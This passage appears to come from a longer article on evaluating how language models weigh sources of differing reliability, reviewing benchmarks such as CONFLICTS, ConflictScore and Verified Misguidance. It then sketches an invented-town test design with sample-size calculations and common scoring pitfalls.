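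If the two possible river levels were equally likely beforehand, taking the records at face value would justify 90% confidence in one forecaster and 50% in the other, a difference of 40 points. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each record, to allow for how short the records are, reduces the difference to about 36. The models' differences ranged from 15.5 points for Llama 3.3 70B to 41.1 for Qwen3.5 27B. Claude Sonnet 4.5's difference of 37.8 was close to what the records justified, while GPT-5's, with reasoning set to a minimum, was only about half of it, at 19.3.

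Guan also asked about other village events, such as a recurring fever that the forecaster blamed on conditions in the goat pens. A good record on river levels is weaker evidence about the causes of fevers, so the difference should shrink. It shrank for Sonnet, from 37.8 to 22.7 points, but GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 trusted the better forecaster about as much on these events as on the river. A model that does this might trust someone's posts about vaccines because that person is an expert on plumbing.

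### Tests of disagreements and citations

Other benchmarks measure neighboring skills. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, tested whether models recognize why search results disagree. Their benchmark, CONFLICTS, has 458 questions with about nine search results each. Human experts sorted the questions into five groups:

| Relationship between the results | Questions | What a good answer does |
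|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | Answers directly |
| Complementary information | 115 | Combines the partial answers |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | Describes the debate neutrally |
| Outdated information | 62 | Gives the latest answer |
| Misinformation | 5 | Ignores the false source |

This improves on WikiContradict, which accepted only answers that reported both sides. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, identified the relationship correctly 65.3% of the time, against 35% for always choosing "no conflict". With an ordinary prompt, the models responded appropriately to 59% to 68% of the questions. Telling them the correct category raised this by an average of 24 points, so a large part of the difficulty was identifying the kind of disagreement.

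CONFLICTS is a weak test of how models handle bad sources. Only five of its questions involve misinformation, so a model could fail all five and still score 99%. Cattan and colleagues suggest that false claims are rare among the top ten results because search engines demote them.

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, examine the finished answer instead. Their method splits the answer into separate claims and has a language model check each claim against every retrieved document. One measure is the share of claims that some documents support and others contradict. The other averages the following ratio over all the claims:

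contradicting documents / (supporting documents + contradicting documents)

Lower scores are better on both measures, and a model can lower them by qualifying its claims. The method detected conflicts with 93.5% accuracy on 2,293 examples. When three models wrote reports from contradictory web pages, about half of their claims conflicted with at least one page. Instructions to hedge hardly helped. For GPT-5.4 Mini, the share of conflicting claims fell from 51.3% to 50.4%, and to 50.2% with more detailed instructions.

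Telling a model about the detected conflicts was more useful. On a two-choice version of TruthfulQA, this raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 84.9% to 89.0%, though three other models gained only 1.0 to 2.4 points.

However, ConflictScore gives every document equal weight, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a search returns ten copies of a joke and one correct page. An answer that repeats the joke gets a better score than the true answer, with a ratio of 1/11 (0.09) rather than 10/11 (0.91). Similarly, in the TruthfulQA experiment, a model first answered correctly that Singapore bans only the import and sale of chewing gum, then changed its answer because several retrieved pages contradicted it.

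The measure can also penalize good attribution. If a report attributes a figure of 300 deaths to one source and 500 to another, the method may extract two separate claims and count both as conflicts, even though the report describes the disagreement fairly.

For *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) audited citations on a much larger scale. They put 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities, where users answer one another's questions on subjects such as medicine and law, to ten models with web search. They then scored 761,495 citations in three ways:

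- **Fidelity.** In 30.6% of cases, the sentence seriously misrepresented the cited page or had no basis in it.
- **Suitability.** In 27.1%, the page was a poor type of source for the subject, such as a personal blog cited on a medical question.
- **Purpose.** In 5.1%, the page's purpose didn't fit the question, such as an advertisement cited for a fact.

Models that did well on one of the first two measures often did badly on the other. Only 8.0% of GPT-5's citations were to unsuitable sources, but 42.3% failed on fidelity. For Claude Haiku, 30.1% failed on suitability and 12.3% on fidelity. A single score for citation quality would have hidden this difference. Models from the same company had similar results, which suggests that the company's search system strongly affects which sources a model cites. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) supports this with a controlled comparison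 in which a model without step-by-step reasoning did better with a good search tool than a reasoning model did with a poor one.

Seo and colleagues scored suitability from a fixed grid of source types and subjects, so a doctor's careful blog post gets the same score as a crank's on the same subject. They also didn't check whether the answers were true. On one question about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion, though some cited the US National Institutes of Health and others cited marketing blogs. The audit provides little evidence about forums because many blocked the program that collected the cited pages.

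### A test a builder could run

None of these tests combines copies, edit histories and anonymous posts that turn out to be right. A test designer could combine them by inventing a small world where each source has a known record, then changing one thing at a time.

Suppose a footbridge in an invented town reopened in either May or June. The town's wiki gives May, and an unsigned post on its message board gives June. The model receives both pages, which are otherwise identical, and a list of 100 earlier claims from the wiki and 100 from unsigned posts, with the correct answers. Of these, 80 of the wiki's claims and 60 of the claims from unsigned posts were correct. Because every claim had two possible answers, the likelihood ratios are 0.8/0.2 = 4 for the wiki and 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 for the post. If both months were equally likely beforehand and the sources make their mistakes independently, the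 odds for May are 4 to 1.5, or a probability of about 73%.

The builder then makes one change to the original item at a time, along with any extra record that the model needs:

| Change | Extra record | Correct confidence in May |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 73% |
| Swap the two source labels | None | 27% |
| Add a mirror of the wiki page | 95% of such pages are copies | 73% |
| Date the wiki's sentence to last year | Year-old sentences were right 90% of the time | 86% |
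| Date the wiki's sentence to the past hour | New sentences were right 60% of the time | 50% |
| Mark the wiki's sentence as disputed | Disputed sentences were right 50% of the time | 40% |
| Move the post to a bridge engineers' forum | Unsigned posts there were right 95% of the time | 17% |

The mirror raises the correct answer by less than one percentage point, according to the copying formula. A model that treated the mirror as an independent source would report 91%. The dispute marker needs a control, such as a tag requesting a photograph for the page, which should leave the answer at 73%. A model that became less confident after seeing any tag would fail this control.

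The builder also has to choose the true answers so that each source's accuracy matches its record. The unsigned post should be right in about 27% of items in the unchanged version and about 83% in the engineers' version. A model that always picks the wiki's answer will then do badly on the engineers' items.

The builder can score the model's stated confidence with the squared penalty described in the previous section. In the unchanged version, the correct confidence of 73% has an average penalty of 0.20. Counting the mirror as independent would raise it to 0.23. Reporting the average shift in confidence for each change is also useful, because a large mistake about copies can change the penalty only slightly.

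The results would be easier to interpret if the builder first asked the question without any pages, then showed the pages in both orders, given the large order effects in the SMeL Test. Asking without pages is especially important with real facts, which the model may already know. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) replaced search results with machine-written pages and found that search agents answered many questions from memory even when every page was wrong.

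A scrambled version of the edit history would be another useful control. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, gave Llama 3.1 8B passages that contradicted the answers it otherwise gave. It adopted the passage's answer 64% of the time when the passage was intact and 32% when it was shuffled. Unrelated passages of similar length had that effect 7% of the time. A model might likewise respond to words such as "reverted" in an edit history rather than to the events the history describes. If a scrambled history changes the answer as much as the real one, the model probably isn't using the sequence of events.

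A capable model might solve the invented town as a probability puzzle, yet ignore the same evidence in ordinary use. It can also do well without knowing anything about real websites. The builder should therefore run a second version with recent facts, real pages and no list of past claims. For example, the questions could be about opening dates that local councils have confirmed since the model's training ended, with conflicting answers from Wikipedia, a named Reddit community and a local newspaper. This version would be slower and more expensive, because the builder would have to check a sample of each source's claims to find out how much weight the source deserves.

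### How many items the test needs

Suppose the builder wants to know whether showing edit histories raises accuracy from 60% to 70%, using different items with and without the histories. The usual standards are a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (5% significance) and an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). These correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula for the number of items in each condition:

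n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 353

The builder therefore needs about 353 items with histories and another 353 without them. With 100 in each group, the test could reliably detect a rise from 51% to 70%, but not a smaller one. Asking about one footbridge ten times doesn't produce ten independent items, because whatever is peculiar about that example affects all ten answers.

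Testing every item in both conditions usually requires fewer items. If the histories changed a wrong answer to a right one on 15% of items and a right answer to a wrong one on 5%, about 155 items would be enough. The number depends on how often answers change in each direction, so a small trial run should come first to estimate those rates.

The mirror needs different treatment because the builder hopes to find almost no effect, and a small sample can miss a real shift. The builder should decide in advance how large a shift is acceptable, perhaps 3 points, and use enough items for the margin of error to stay within that limit.

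### Ways the test can mislead

A model may recognize that the facts in a test are invented. Ahdritz and Kleiman noticed that models occasionally suspected the information was fictional, and a model that has never heard of a large federal agency has good reason to doubt it exists. It might refuse to answer because of that doubt, and the refusal would look like skill at rejecting bad sources. Small local facts arouse less suspicion than billion-dollar agencies. The builder can also ask the model afterwards whether each item seemed real and report the items it doubted separately.

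A model can judge a text by its writing style instead of its source. In the SMeL Test, the fan fiction reads like fiction, so a model could reject it without looking at the web address. When Ahdritz and Kleiman switched to real news articles with more similar styles, GPT-4o's failure rate rose from an average of 20.3% to 28.8%, and Gemini's rose from 9.3% to 24.0%. The footbridge test avoids this problem by putting different labels on identical text. A fuller version could also put a forum label on encyclopedia prose and an encyclopedia label on a chatty post, to measure the effects of style and source separately.

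A test can also reward a system for distrusting every forum. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would get a perfect score on the first SMeL task. DeepStress has a similar weakness in one of its settings. It gives a correct answer 1 point and a wrong answer none, and an agent that declines to answer gets:

1 − (share that look trustworthy × share that are relevant × share that are accurate)

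If every page is relevant and accurate but looks untrustworthy, declining to answer earns a full point, the same as finding the right answer. Rousseau and colleagues argue that nobody should have to rely on a source that appears unreliable. This scoring makes sense for medical advice from a known hoax site, but it would also give full marks to a system that ignored every accurate forum post. In the footbridge test, the builder could count a refusal as 50% confidence. A refusal on the engineers' items would then be penalized 0.25, compared with an average of about 0.14 for a model that gives the forum the right weight.

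Finally, a grader can have the same bias the test is meant to detect. Cattan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade answers, including its own, and it agreed with human judgments on 89 of 100 examples. An error rate of 11% may be acceptable if the errors are spread evenly across source types. But if a system is right 70% of the time whether its answer comes from a forum or a newspaper, and the grader wrongly rejects 11% of the correct answers that cite forums, the system will appear to be right only 62% of the time on forum items, an 8-point gap caused by the grader alone.

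Human labels can be wrong too. Liu and colleagues examined 50 of ConflictScore's apparent errors and found that 28 were mistakes in the datasets' labels. The footbridge test needs no grader, because the model outputs a probability and the builder knows the correct month. For written answers, the builder can hide the sources' names from the grader and have people check a sample of the grader's decisions for each type of source.
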